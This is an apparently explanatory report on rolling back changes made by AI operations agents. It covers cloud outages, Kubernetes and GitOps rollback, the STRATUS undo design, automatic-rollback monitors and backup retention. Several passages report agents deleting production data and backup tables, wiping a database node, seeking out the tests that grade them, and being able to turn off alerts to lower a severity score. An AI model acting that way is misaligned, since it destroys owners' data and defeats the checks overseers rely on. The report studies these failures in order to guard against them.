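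According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company based its decision to release the file on a stress test in March, trust in its automatic validator, and four earlier releases that had worked. But the test and the earlier releases had never used the 21st field, and the validator was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply all 21 values.

### Why did CrowdStrike's machines stay down?

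CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that came online after that were safe, but the file had already affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, 2024).

A crashed machine could recover by itself only if it stayed on long enough after a restart to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to connect machines by cable, which would get them online faster than Wi-Fi. If a machine crashed again, someone had to start it in a limited repair mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. Owners of virtual servers had easier options, such as attaching the disk to a working server to delete the file, or rolling back to a snapshot from before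 04:09.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour, but repairing the machines took days because the usual way of delivering a fix required them to start, which they could no longer do.

The shop could have the same problem if its agent changed a network setting and cut off the server. The old settings would be safe in Git, but nobody could send them to the server over its normal connection. Staff need another way in, such as the hosting company's emergency console, and they should test it in advance.

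Microsoft has since added such a route to Windows 11, called quick machine recovery. Microsoft's *Announcing General Availability* explains that a PC that cannot start can connect to the internet from a repair environment and download a fix. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, notes that Microsoft still has to provide the fix, and that disk encryption may still require staff to deal with PCs one at a time.

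### How did Cloudflare restore an earlier file?

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Every five minutes, its systems generated a file that helps the network recognise bots. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed some database permissions, and an unchanged query began to return duplicate rows. The resulting file exceeded a size limit in Cloudflare's traffic software, which failed. Cloudflare (2025) published this timeline the same day:

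| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail (the report's opening gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two services fall back to an older version of the traffic software, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation of new files and successfully test the earlier one |
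| 14:30 | The earlier file is in place worldwide and most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

The main failure therefore lasted about three hours. In a plan published that December, Cloudflare said it lasted roughly two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match the company's own timeline.

Engineers spent most of the outage finding the cause, and distributing the earlier file took only six minutes after the successful test. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. This pattern looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time for an unrelated reason.

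Rolling back the traffic software only partly fixed the problem because the older version couldn't use the bad file properly either. It kept traffic moving but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people. Engineers also had to turn off automatic file creation, or a new bad file could have replaced the good one within five minutes.

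Since a redesign completed in spring 2026, Cloudflare's software rejects a configuration file it can't read and keeps using the previous one. If it has no previous file, it lets traffic through. This would have helped in November, but it can't catch a readable but wrong setting, such as the shop's payment address.

### Can staff simply ask for the old version?

In a declarative system, an operator describes the desired state and software works out how to reach it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across groups of servers, works this way. *Controllers*, part of its manual, compares the process to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature someone has set. Repeatedly comparing the actual state with the desired state and correcting the difference is called reconciliation.

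The shop could declare in Kubernetes that it wants three copies of build 213. If one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. To roll back, staff change the declaration to build 212, and Kubernetes gradually replaces the copies. They don't need to list the steps that led to the bad state, which helps when an agent has taken hundreds.

Kubernetes' *Deployments* describes an `undo` command that by default restores the previous revision, whether or not it worked. If an agent made two bad changes in a row, `undo` would restore the first, so staff should give the number of the revision they want. Kubernetes keeps ten old revisions by default, so an agent that made eleven different changes, each of which started normally but broke checkout, could push the last good revision out of the history.

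The command also restores only the template that describes each copy of the application. If the shop stores its payment address in a separate settings object, Kubernetes will bring back the old build but leave the wrong address in place.

Many organisations keep their declarations in Git and let software apply them, a practice called GitOps. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon and Red Hat, requires a complete, unchangeable history of the desired state and software that continuously tries to apply that state. The history gives staff a good record of an agent's changes, but the software can also undo a rollback. If staff correct only the live system, Git still contains the faulty declaration, and the software may apply it again.

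Argo CD, a GitOps tool for Kubernetes, doesn't allow a rollback while automatic syncing is on. With its self-healing option on, it tries to reverse direct changes to the live system after five seconds by default. Argo Rollouts, a related tool, can return the live system to the stable version, but it writes nothing to Git. Staff therefore have to correct the configuration declared in Git as well, or pause syncing until they have done so.

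Restoring an old configuration can delete resources that hold data. If the shop goes back to a Terraform configuration written before it added its orders database, Terraform may plan to delete that database because the configuration doesn't include it. Staff should read the list of planned deletions before they approve the rollback.

Other agents can also interfere with a rollback. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to remove a server permanently while another tries to delete and recreate it. Depending on the timing, the first agent may keep retrying until it deletes the replacement, or the second may recreate a server that was supposed to be removed. Tools such as Terraform don't prevent this because each tracks only the changes in its own workflow. Li and colleagues are building a layer that checks agents'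 requests against one another before they reach the cloud provider. They have tested it on only six operations, so for now it is safer to pause every agent that can change the system before rolling it back.

### Switching traffic, redeploying or turning off a feature

Besides redeploying an old version, the shop could keep the old version running and send customers to it, or use a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off.

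| Method | What the shop needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch traffic to the old copy | Servers still running the old version | The shop pays for extra servers, and both versions usually share one database |
| Redeploy the old version | The stored build and its settings | Customers wait while the old version starts |
| Turn off a feature flag | A program that can run with the feature off | It reverses only the code behind the flag, and the "off" state may be untested |

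Switching traffic is usually faster than redeploying because the old version is already running. It makes sense for the hours after a risky release, when a rollback is most likely. Turning off a feature flag can be just as fast and leaves unrelated improvements in place, but somebody has to know which feature is at fault.

Turning something off is also a configuration change and can itself cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used its kill switch, an emergency version of a flag, to turn off an internal testing tool. According to Cloudflare's report that day, staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule. The switch skipped the rule, but part of the program still tried to use the rule's result. The outage affected websites accounting for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare served and lasted from 08:47 until 09:12 UTC. Service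 returned one minute after engineers reversed the change. The error had been in the code for years, and a test with the rule turned off would probably have found it.

### When the old code can no longer run

None of these methods works if the new version has changed the database in a way that the old version can't handle. Suppose the shop's website stores each customer's name in a column called `full_name`. The agent writes a new version that uses `first_name` and `last_name` instead. At 10:00 it copies the names across, drops the old column and deploys the new code.

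At 10:20 staff discover that the new version calculates delivery charges wrongly, so they redeploy the old one. The old version queries the database for `full_name`, gets an error, and cannot load any customer's account, so checkout now fails completely.

Staff could restore the database to its state before 10:00, but they would lose 20 minutes of orders. They could instead recreate the column by combining the two new ones. That wouldn't work if the agent had dropped data the shop can't reconstruct from other data, such as delivery instructions.

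The problem can appear even without a rollback. Kubernetes normally replaces copies of an application gradually, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. The old copies would start failing as soon as the agent dropped the column.

The usual solution is to add the new columns first and remove the old one much later. The shop would go through four versions of its website:

| Step | Change | Which versions can staff return to? |
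|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the two new columns and allow them to be empty | Version A, the original, still runs and ignores them |
| 2 | Deploy version B, which writes names to both the old and new columns but reads the old one | A |
| 3 | Copy existing customers' names into the new columns | A, but staff must repeat the copying before they move forward again |
| 4 | Deploy version C, which still writes to both but reads the new columns | A or B |
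| 5 | Make the old column optional and deploy version D, which uses only the new columns | C, because A and B would not find the names of recent customers |
| 6 | Drop `full_name` | None of the earlier versions |

If the delivery charges go wrong after step 4, staff can return to version B or A without touching the data. Before step 6, they should wait until D has run well long enough that they no longer expect to need C, then make a backup. After step 6, they should remove the "good" label from A, B and C, since none of them can run on the new database.

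This method takes more releases and stores every name twice for a while. After step 5, it also leaves a column that appears to have no purpose. An agent told to tidy the database might drop that column early, much as agents in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues deleted backup tables. The shop should record when anyone may remove the column and give the agent's everyday login no permission to drop it.

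### Rolling back the agent itself

The agent has a configuration too, and changing it can turn a reliable agent into a destructive one. The configuration consists mainly of the AI model, its written instructions, its tools and permissions, and its stored memory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal plan to restore the old instructions. Besides the earlier configuration, the shop should record the versions of tools and interfaces, the feature flags, and which memory format each version of the agent can read.

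These parts depend on one another. For example, new instructions might tell the agent to check a stock count with a tool that the older setup doesn't have. The shop should number all the parts together as one release and test it on ordinary jobs, including some where the right response is to refuse or ask.

An agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own updates. The same paper reports simulations of 3,000 series of updates with an evaluator that rated them too favourably. At the highest level of optimism tested, a simple acceptance rule led to harmful updates in 2,997 of the series. The paper's stricter rule led to none, although with the smallest samples it was less likely to accept useful updates. Because these are simulations, the exact numbers matter less than the danger of letting an overly generous evaluator decide which configurations count as good.

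Memory is harder to roll back than instructions because it changes as the agent works. Suppose the agent wrongly notes that the live database is the test copy, then saves several plans based on that note. Deleting the note would leave the plans in place. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier version, and contrasts it with a Google Cloud feature that rolls back individual entries. Restoring the whole memory removes the plans too, but also erases anything useful the agent has learned since that version was saved.

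ChronoMem lets users describe the version they want in ordinary language. This is convenient, but an exact version number is less error-prone when recovering from an incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests keeping an unchangeable record of events and building the agent's working memory from it. The shop could then rebuild the memory without the mistaken note and keep the useful lessons.

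An agent's restored memory may also be out of date. If the memory is rolled back to Monday but the database is not, the agent might expect a column that staff dropped on Wednesday. The agent needs to check the current state of the system before it resumes work.

Staff should handle permissions separately, because an old configuration may restore access that they have deliberately removed. If the shop took away the agent's right to drop tables after Tuesday's accident, returning to Monday's configuration would give it back. Staff should restore the old instructions and tools but keep whichever permissions are stricter, even if some jobs fail until staff test the new combination.

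The shop may not be able to restore the old model. Companies that offer AI models over the internet retire old versions, usually on a date they announce in advance, after which requests to them fail. Some also offer a general model name that they later point to a newer version. If the shop recorded only the general name, it may believe it has restored its old agent when it is running a different model.

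Once a provider retires the model, saved configurations that depend on it no longer count as good. The old instructions are untested on a newer model, which may interpret them differently or use the tools in another way. The shop should test a replacement before the retirement date so that it has another good configuration ready. A business that runs a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy if it also keeps the software and hardware to run it. More simply, the bicycle shop can switch the agent off and have staff correct the stock counts by hand until a replacement passes the checks.

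## When should a rollback start without a human?

Deciding to roll back can take much longer than the rollback itself. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers took almost three hours to start a rollback that took six minutes. A monitoring program can trigger a rollback within seconds, at any hour. It can also trigger one by mistake and undo good work, so automatic rollback suits cases where the program detects damage reliably and a mistaken rollback does little harm.

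### From baseline to rollback

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has to change the address of the payment service again. With automatic rollback, the change goes through these steps:

1. The monitor records a baseline of how the website normally behaves, for example that 2% of checkouts fail.
2. The shop gives the new setting to a tenth of its customers and leaves the others on the old one. Engineers call this a staged or canary release.
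3. The monitor compares the two groups over the same period. If it compared today with yesterday, it might blame the agent for a bank's outage, which would affect both groups equally.
4. It checks whether the difference exceeds a threshold, such as three times the normal share of failures.
5. It waits to see whether the difference lasts, because restarting a program often causes a few errors.
6. If the difference lasts, the monitor returns everyone to the old setting and suspends the agent.
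7. It places a test order. If that fails too, the setting may not have been the cause, so the monitor calls a member of staff and tries nothing else.

If the new setting works, the shop extends it to half of its customers and then to all of them.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026), a study of AI agents that repair applications made of many small services, gives exact numbers for such a rule. The baseline is the average over the 60 seconds before the agent's first action. The rule ignores the first 5 seconds after the action, then counts the action as harmful if the service stays more than 10% worse than the baseline for 30 seconds. Bindschaedler used the rule to score experiments, but it could also trigger a rollback. It would take at least 35 seconds to do so, which is acceptable for a slow website but too late to prevent a deletion like the one by PocketOS's agent, which deleted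 a volume in nine seconds.

A staged release also needs enough customers. If 40 people an hour try to check out and a tenth of them get the new setting, the monitor has only four checkouts an hour to check. A setting that breaks every payment would show up within the hour, but one that breaks one payment in ten might not. It would take 29 checkouts, or more than seven hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and a single failure could just be an expired card. A small shop would do better to try the setting on half of its customers, or to have a program place test orders.

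Staged release works for code and settings because the shop can run two versions side by side, but not for a command sent to the live database, which all customers share. The nearest equivalent there is to change data in small batches. If the agent had changed 100 postcodes and then waited for a check, the shop would have had only 100 bad postcodes to repair.

### Which signals reveal damaged data?

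Most monitors track errors and response times, which reveal a dropped orders table because checkout stops. They did not reveal the missing zeros in the shop's postcodes, because no update or page failed. An error rate measures whether the software can answer a request, not whether the data in the answer is correct.

The monitor therefore has to watch the data as well:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Likely false alarm |
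|---|---|---|---|
| Rows deleted per minute | A staging cleanup that an agent runs on production | Slow deletion over several days | The monthly removal of old records |
| Changes to the schema | A dropped table or column | Anything done to individual rows | A planned software release |
| Falling number of rows in a table | An emptied table, whichever command emptied it | Deletions that new orders offset | Moving old orders to an archive |
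| Rows updated per minute | A new price written over every product | A wrong change to a few rows | A genuine sale |
| Values that break a format rule | Postcodes that have lost a digit | Wrong values in the right format | A new country with different postcodes |

Combining these signals helps. A counter of deleted rows may not register a command that empties a whole table at once, but the number of remaining rows would drop to zero. The size of the table's files is a poor substitute for the row count, because in PostgreSQL the files usually stay the same size after an agent deletes rows.

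The shop can set each limit from its own history. If the agent normally deletes fewer than 20 rows a minute, a limit of 200 leaves room for a busy day. A single dropped table can trigger a rollback immediately, since this agent never has a reason to drop one.

These alarms come after at least some of the damage, and the right automatic response is often milder than a rollback. The monitor can suspend the agent's login at once, which stops further damage and is easy to reverse. It can also start restoring a snapshot to a second server while someone checks the alarm. If the alarm is false, the shop has paid for an hour of computing. Replacing the live database automatically is much riskier because it discards every order since the snapshot, and it can't reverse external effects such as payments.

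### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Most changes are harmless, so even an accurate monitor will roll back many good ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, of which 1% are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of the harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones would roll back about 20 harmless changes a day, along with 9 or 10 harmful ones.

| | Harmful changes | Harmless changes | Total |
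|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled back | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Left in place | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the rollbacks are mistakes, and one harmful change still gets through every two days. Automatic rollback is worthwhile if 9.5 × *B* is greater than 19.8 × *C*, where *B* is the loss the shop avoids when the monitor rolls back a harmful change immediately instead of waiting for a person, and *C* is the loss from rolling back a harmless one. This means *B* must be more than about 2.1 times *C*.

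A website setting easily meets this condition. If a broken setting would cost $400 in sales before anyone noticed, and a mistaken rollback costs $5 because the agent has to repeat its work, the monitor saves $3,800 a day and wastes $99.

Mistakenly restoring the whole database might cost the shop $300 in lost orders and staff time. Starting a needed restore immediately might save only $200, because a person would have made the same decision ten minutes later. With automatic restores, the shop would save $1,900 a day but lose $5,940 a day, so it should let the monitor suspend the agent and leave the restore to staff.

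In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* the false-alarm rate, automatic rollback pays when

*B* / *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *d*).

A better agent therefore makes the same monitor less useful. If only one change in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor correctly rolls back 0.95 changes a day and mistakenly rolls back 20. *B* must then be 21 times *C*. A team that upgrades its agent should review its thresholds.

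Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms. If each signal has the same rates as before and their errors are unrelated, the pair would produce 0.4 false alarms a day and still catch nine of the ten harmful changes. In practice, their errors are seldom unrelated. A sale, for example, changes many prices and brings unusual traffic, so it could set off a false alarm on both signals at once.

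The shop has to measure these rates itself. It can run the monitor for a few weeks with rollback turned off and count the alarms that staff judge to be false. To estimate the detection rate, it can deliberately make harmful changes in a test copy. That estimate will probably be too high, because people tend to test the mistakes they have already thought of.

Businesses seem to draw a similar line between low-risk and high-risk actions. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 400 people by the analyst firm Omdia, in which 86% were comfortable with AI making low-risk configuration changes on its own. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* quotes Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games company Krafton, who considers the risk too high when AI could take a critical action that is hard to roll back. Krafton keeps people in charge of incidents and has still cut its average repair time from 53.5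 minutes to 10.3. Companies gain less from automatic rollback when their staff respond quickly.

### How STRATUS decides whether to undo a repair

Deciding when to roll back is harder when an agent is repairing a failing system, because the system is already unhealthy and a good repair can briefly make it worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges each attempted repair by its result and undoes any that leaves the failing system in a worse state. It uses four agents, one each to detect failures, diagnose them, attempt repairs and undo failed attempts.

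STRATUS measures the condition of the system with a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive numbers that reflect how serious each kind of problem is. A service promise might be that pages load within a second. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, a system with six alerts, three broken service promises and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. A complete crash has infinite severity.

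Each repair is a transaction, meaning a group of commands that STRATUS either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. STRATUS records a checkpoint of the system before the first command.
2. The repair agent runs its commands in order, up to a limit of 20.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and the score is no higher than at the checkpoint, it commits the repair.
4. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

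STRATUS compares severity only at the beginning and the end, so it allows repairs that cause temporary disruption. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent stops an application, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes the commands, and severity returns to 15.

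Chen and colleagues describe the severity values of 24 and 30 as hidden because the other agents see only the state before and after the transaction. But customers would have used the website while its severity was 30, and the rule doesn't limit how bad the system can get before the undo or how long that lasts.

To make repairs reversible, STRATUS records each command on a stack before running it, along with the earlier state of whatever the command affects. The undo agent makes no judgements of its own. It starts with the newest record, so it reverses the last change first. If a setting was changed from A to B and then from B to C, the undo agent must restore B and then A, because the opposite order would leave the setting at B. Each step is fairly simple in Kubernetes, which can calculate the changes needed to return to a declared state.

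This works only for changes that STRATUS can reverse, so STRATUS rejects destructive commands or replaces them. For instance, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume.

### What the proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that severity, as the agents see it between transactions, never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the failure. They call this property transactional no-regression. It depends on three assumptions:

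- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the checkpoint exactly.
- Each transaction has a limited number of commands.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that no step can break it. At the start, severity equals its initial level by definition. An agent that only reads information changes nothing. A repair commits only if it leaves severity the same or lower, and an aborted repair returns the system to a state where severity was already at or below its initial level. These are the only possible steps, so severity never exceeds its initial level, however many repairs the agent attempts.

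The proof is sound, but it does not show that STRATUS will ever fix the problem. The rule allows a repair that leaves severity unchanged, so an agent could replace one fault with another of equal severity. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts. In production, a disk can fail or traffic can double between two repairs, and severity will rise whatever the agents do.

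The hardest assumption to meet is that an action can be undone exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with the outside world. Restoring the number of running copies is easy, but those copies may have written thousands of rows before the rollback.

### Does undo help an agent fix more problems?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. All three versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

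| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS, with retry and undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did, because each new attempt had to deal with both the original fault and whatever the previous attempt had broken. With undo, every attempt started from the original fault, and the agent retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems and at least five times in more than 30%.

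The difference is large, but the test had only 13 problems, so each one accounts for 7.7 percentage points. The models also date from 2024, and a model that usually finds the right repair on its first attempt has less need for undo.

A second test in the same paper showed no benefit from undo. STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems from another benchmark, ITBench, both with undo and without it. In eight of the 18, the agent could clear the fault by restarting the affected programs, because the software that created the fault did not recognise the restarted copies. A real misconfiguration would remain after a restart. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against undo, though it suggests that agents will find an easy way to turn off an alert if one exists.

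Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) designed *SREGym* to close such loopholes. It presents 90 failures in a live simulated cloud, hides the software that causes them, and checks whether the system has really recovered instead of counting alerts. The researchers ran each agent three times on every problem, both with and without noise, meaning short, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

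| Agent and model | Failures fixed, quiet | Failures fixed, with noise | Diagnosed and fixed, quiet | Diagnosed and fixed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built STRATUS, credit undo and retry for its top score in a quiet system. The comparison only modestly supports their explanation. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo mechanism, scored within three points of STRATUS using the same model. In a noisy system, Claude Code scored 15 points higher than STRATUS.

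Undo does seem to help when the agent misunderstands the problem, because the agent can safely keep trying other fixes. In a quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still fixed 61.5% of the failures it had diagnosed wrongly, and it made about twice as many attempts on those as on the ones it had diagnosed correctly.

Noise may be a particular difficulty for a system that relies on a severity score. STRATUS would undo a good repair if an unrelated program crashed during it and raised the severity, and would keep a bad repair if a disturbance happened to end during it and lowered the severity. Clark and colleagues found a more general cause in the agents' records. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they saw. Comparing against a group that did not receive the change, as in a staged release, would help with misleading severity scores but not with this tendency.

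Newer models have replaced those in the table, so current agents would probably score higher. Later work on SREGym has focused on cost and speed. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, says its own model is competitive with leading ones at no more than half the cost, but the article gives no scores. In *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), an agent could rewrite its own tools and instructions while it worked. This cut the median time to a diagnosis by 35% on 20 SREGym incidents, with comparable accuracy.

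These results all come from simulated systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists rollback of agents' actions among recommended practices but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Rollback loops

A monitor and an agent can repeatedly undo each other's changes. Suppose the monitor restores the old payment address at 15:00. The agent, which still has instructions to update the address, sees the old one and changes it again. The monitor rolls that back too, and checkout fails briefly in every cycle.

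The simplest protection is to suspend the agent whenever the monitor rolls back its work, and to limit the number of rollbacks. For example, after a second rollback of the same setting within an hour, the monitor could leave the last known good configuration in place and call a person. STRATUS allows nine retries after the first attempt, with up to 20 commands per attempt, for a maximum of 200 commands. That is reasonable in a benchmark but a lot for a live shop.

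An agent also needs a record of its failed attempts that a rollback can't erase. Krentsel and colleagues keep this history in a log that the agent can add to but not change. They roll back the agent's code, stored data and working environment separately, and the log survives all three rollbacks. A program outside the agent's control decides whether a new version of the agent's code may take effect. By default it checks only that the new version builds, so it would not stop a harmful version that runs well.

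Lost messages can cause another kind of repetition. *UndoBench* (2026) tested how agents recover when a request succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, and found that they often performed the action twice. A monitor could make the same mistake. If it sends Kubernetes the `undo` command, receives no reply and sends it again, the second command can restore the faulty version, which the first rollback made the previous one. If the request names the exact version to restore, repeating it does no harm.

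### When several people and programs make changes

STRATUS stops its own agents from making changes at the same time, but its lock does not cover staff, customers or other software. Suppose STRATUS records a checkpoint at 15:00, an engineer corrects a password in the same settings at 15:02, and STRATUS aborts its repair at 15:04. Restoring the checkpoint would also remove the engineer's correction. The severity score could be misleading too, because the agent might get the credit for the engineer's work.

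Locking the whole system during every repair would prevent this but would also hold up unrelated work. Bindschaedler uses narrower locks. Each repair has a list of the services it will touch, and a small trusted program runs repairs at the same time only if their lists do not overlap. Just before a repair takes effect, the program also checks that the conditions the agent relied on are still true. These safeguards cover only changes made through the program, so the shop would have to route its engineers' changes through it as well.

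The trusted program accepts only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration, and each has a defined way to retry, reverse or offset it. In Bindschaedler's live tests, agents with unrestricted commands made the service worse in 90% of 30 incidents, while agents limited to the seven actions never did so in 90 incidents. With so few incidents, the true rate for the limited agents could still be several per cent, and the test applications handled only about 30 requests a second.

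The same experiments suggest keeping AI out of the decision to roll back when a fixed rule is enough. The GPT-4 agents spent about 13 seconds reasoning. For services that Kubernetes could restart by itself in about 10 seconds, this more than doubled the recovery time, to about 23 seconds.

### When the score misses the damage

A severity score only helps prevent the kinds of harm it counts. STRATUS counts alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines, but not missing rows. If the shop's agent removed the zeros from every postcode during a repair, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would commit the change.

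Destroying data can even improve the score. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, five orders broke the nightly report. If an agent deleted those orders, the alert would clear, severity would fall, and the rule would accept the deletion as a successful repair. The shop could add failed data checks to the score, but a large enough improvement elsewhere might outweigh them. It is safer to make the checks a separate condition, so that a repair that loses rows never commits automatically, whatever its score.

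Even a simple health check can miss a failure. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the failure because it also sends requests as a customer would, and it then found the right program.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains wrong after an apparently successful repair, giving 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (after a restart, for example), and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure reflects those tasks more than agents generally. The figure for lasting repairs matters more for automatic rollback, because a monitor that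 checks only whether the website works now may mark a configuration as good although it will fail at the next restart.

The model made a large difference. Claude Code averaged 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the SREGym results, and 89.2% with the newer Fable 5. Even Fable 5 completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

The agent must also be unable to change the monitor. An agent with permission to edit alerts could lower its severity score by turning them off. Gao and colleagues flagged 27 of the 16,511 commands in the agents' records as risky, and in 22 of those an agent was looking for the tests that would grade its work or trying to use them. A rollback rule is also a kind of test, so, like the backups, it should run under a login the agent can't access.

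### Agents that destroy evidence while repairing

An agent can ruin a recovery before it attempts any repair. In one InfraBench task, agents must recover data from a damaged SQLite database. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate log file until it copies them into the main file. Even opening the database can cause SQLite to process the log and discard the records needed for recovery. Of the 18 combinations that Gao and colleagues tested, 13 made this kind of mistake in at least one attempt.

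A severity score is no protection here, because the database was already broken and the score may be the same before and after the log disappears. STRATUS's undo might not help either, because an agent has no reason to record a checkpoint before a command it treats as read-only.

Some agents deliberately destroyed useful data to get a system working. After a network fault, one wiped a Cassandra database node to make it rejoin the cluster. This can be a legitimate repair if the other nodes hold all its data, but if the wiped node had the only copy of recent orders, those orders are lost. The service would still look healthy, so a monitor that checks its health would not start a rollback.

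The remedy is to copy the damaged system before anybody investigates it. When an alarm sounds, the monitor should suspend the agent, take a snapshot of the disks, including any log files, and lock that snapshot. A repair agent can then investigate a writable clone, where opening the wrong file does no harm. The shop's hourly snapshots cannot replace this copy because they predate the accident, and the damaged disk may hold the only record of orders that customers have placed since.

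## What do recovery-time and data-loss objectives require when agents run operations?

The bicycle shop set both objectives at one hour and met them partly by luck. A business that lets agents run its operations should work out beforehand how much data it could lose and how long it could be down. In a much larger shop, for example, customers and staff might make 50 writes (new or changed records) a second to a 2 TB database.

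### How much does a deletion lose?

Suppose an agent deletes the storage volume under this database 47 minutes after the last hourly snapshot. If a copy of the snapshot survives elsewhere, the shop loses everything written since then:

50 writes × 60 seconds × 47 minutes = 141,000 writes

A deletion just before the next snapshot would have destroyed 180,000 writes. The shop could reduce that loss by also copying the database's log of changes to another site every 60 seconds. It would then lose at most a minute of work, or 3,000 writes, if each copy arrived instantly. If copies take ten seconds to arrive, the worst case is 70 seconds of work, or 3,500 writes. With that delay, a shop with a one-minute RPO would have to copy its log at least every 50 seconds.

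### Why a short RPO does not help with silent corruption

Now suppose the agent wrongly alters 200 rows a second for six hours before anybody notices, leaving 4.32 million bad rows. Customers and staff make 1.08 million good writes in the same period.

The off-site log is never much more than a minute behind, so the shop meets its RPO throughout. But the log contains both good and bad changes. If staff restore the newest copy, they get all 4.32 million bad rows back. If they return to the moment before the agent began, they lose the 1.08 million good writes. They may be able to separate the two, but that is much slower than a restore.

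Copying the log every second would not change these figures, because they depend on how long the damage goes unnoticed:

| Staff notice after | Bad rows | Good writes that a full rollback discards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 180,000 |
| 6 hours | 4,320,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 24 hours | 17,280,000 | 4,320,000 |

The shop therefore needs a third limit alongside its RPO and RTO, for how long wrong data may go unnoticed. Google runs most of its checks on Gmail's stored data daily, and its developers rely on them to catch, within 24 hours, bugs that make the data inconsistent. A 24-hour limit would be far too long for the larger shop with an agent working at this speed.

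### How long should a business keep its copies?

A clean copy has to last until staff have noticed the damage and finished restoring. It may also be almost one backup interval older than the damage. The minimum is therefore:

retention = time to notice + time to decide and restore + one backup interval

If a company with daily backups takes nine days to notice bad data and one day to restore a clean backup, it has to keep each backup for at least 11 days.

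Restoring data can take up much of the recovery time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a restore rate of about 10 million objects an hour, so restoring a billion takes just over four days. Google Cloud keeps deleted objects for seven days by default, which would leave a customer restoring that many objects less than three days to notice the loss. Customers can extend the period to 90 days.

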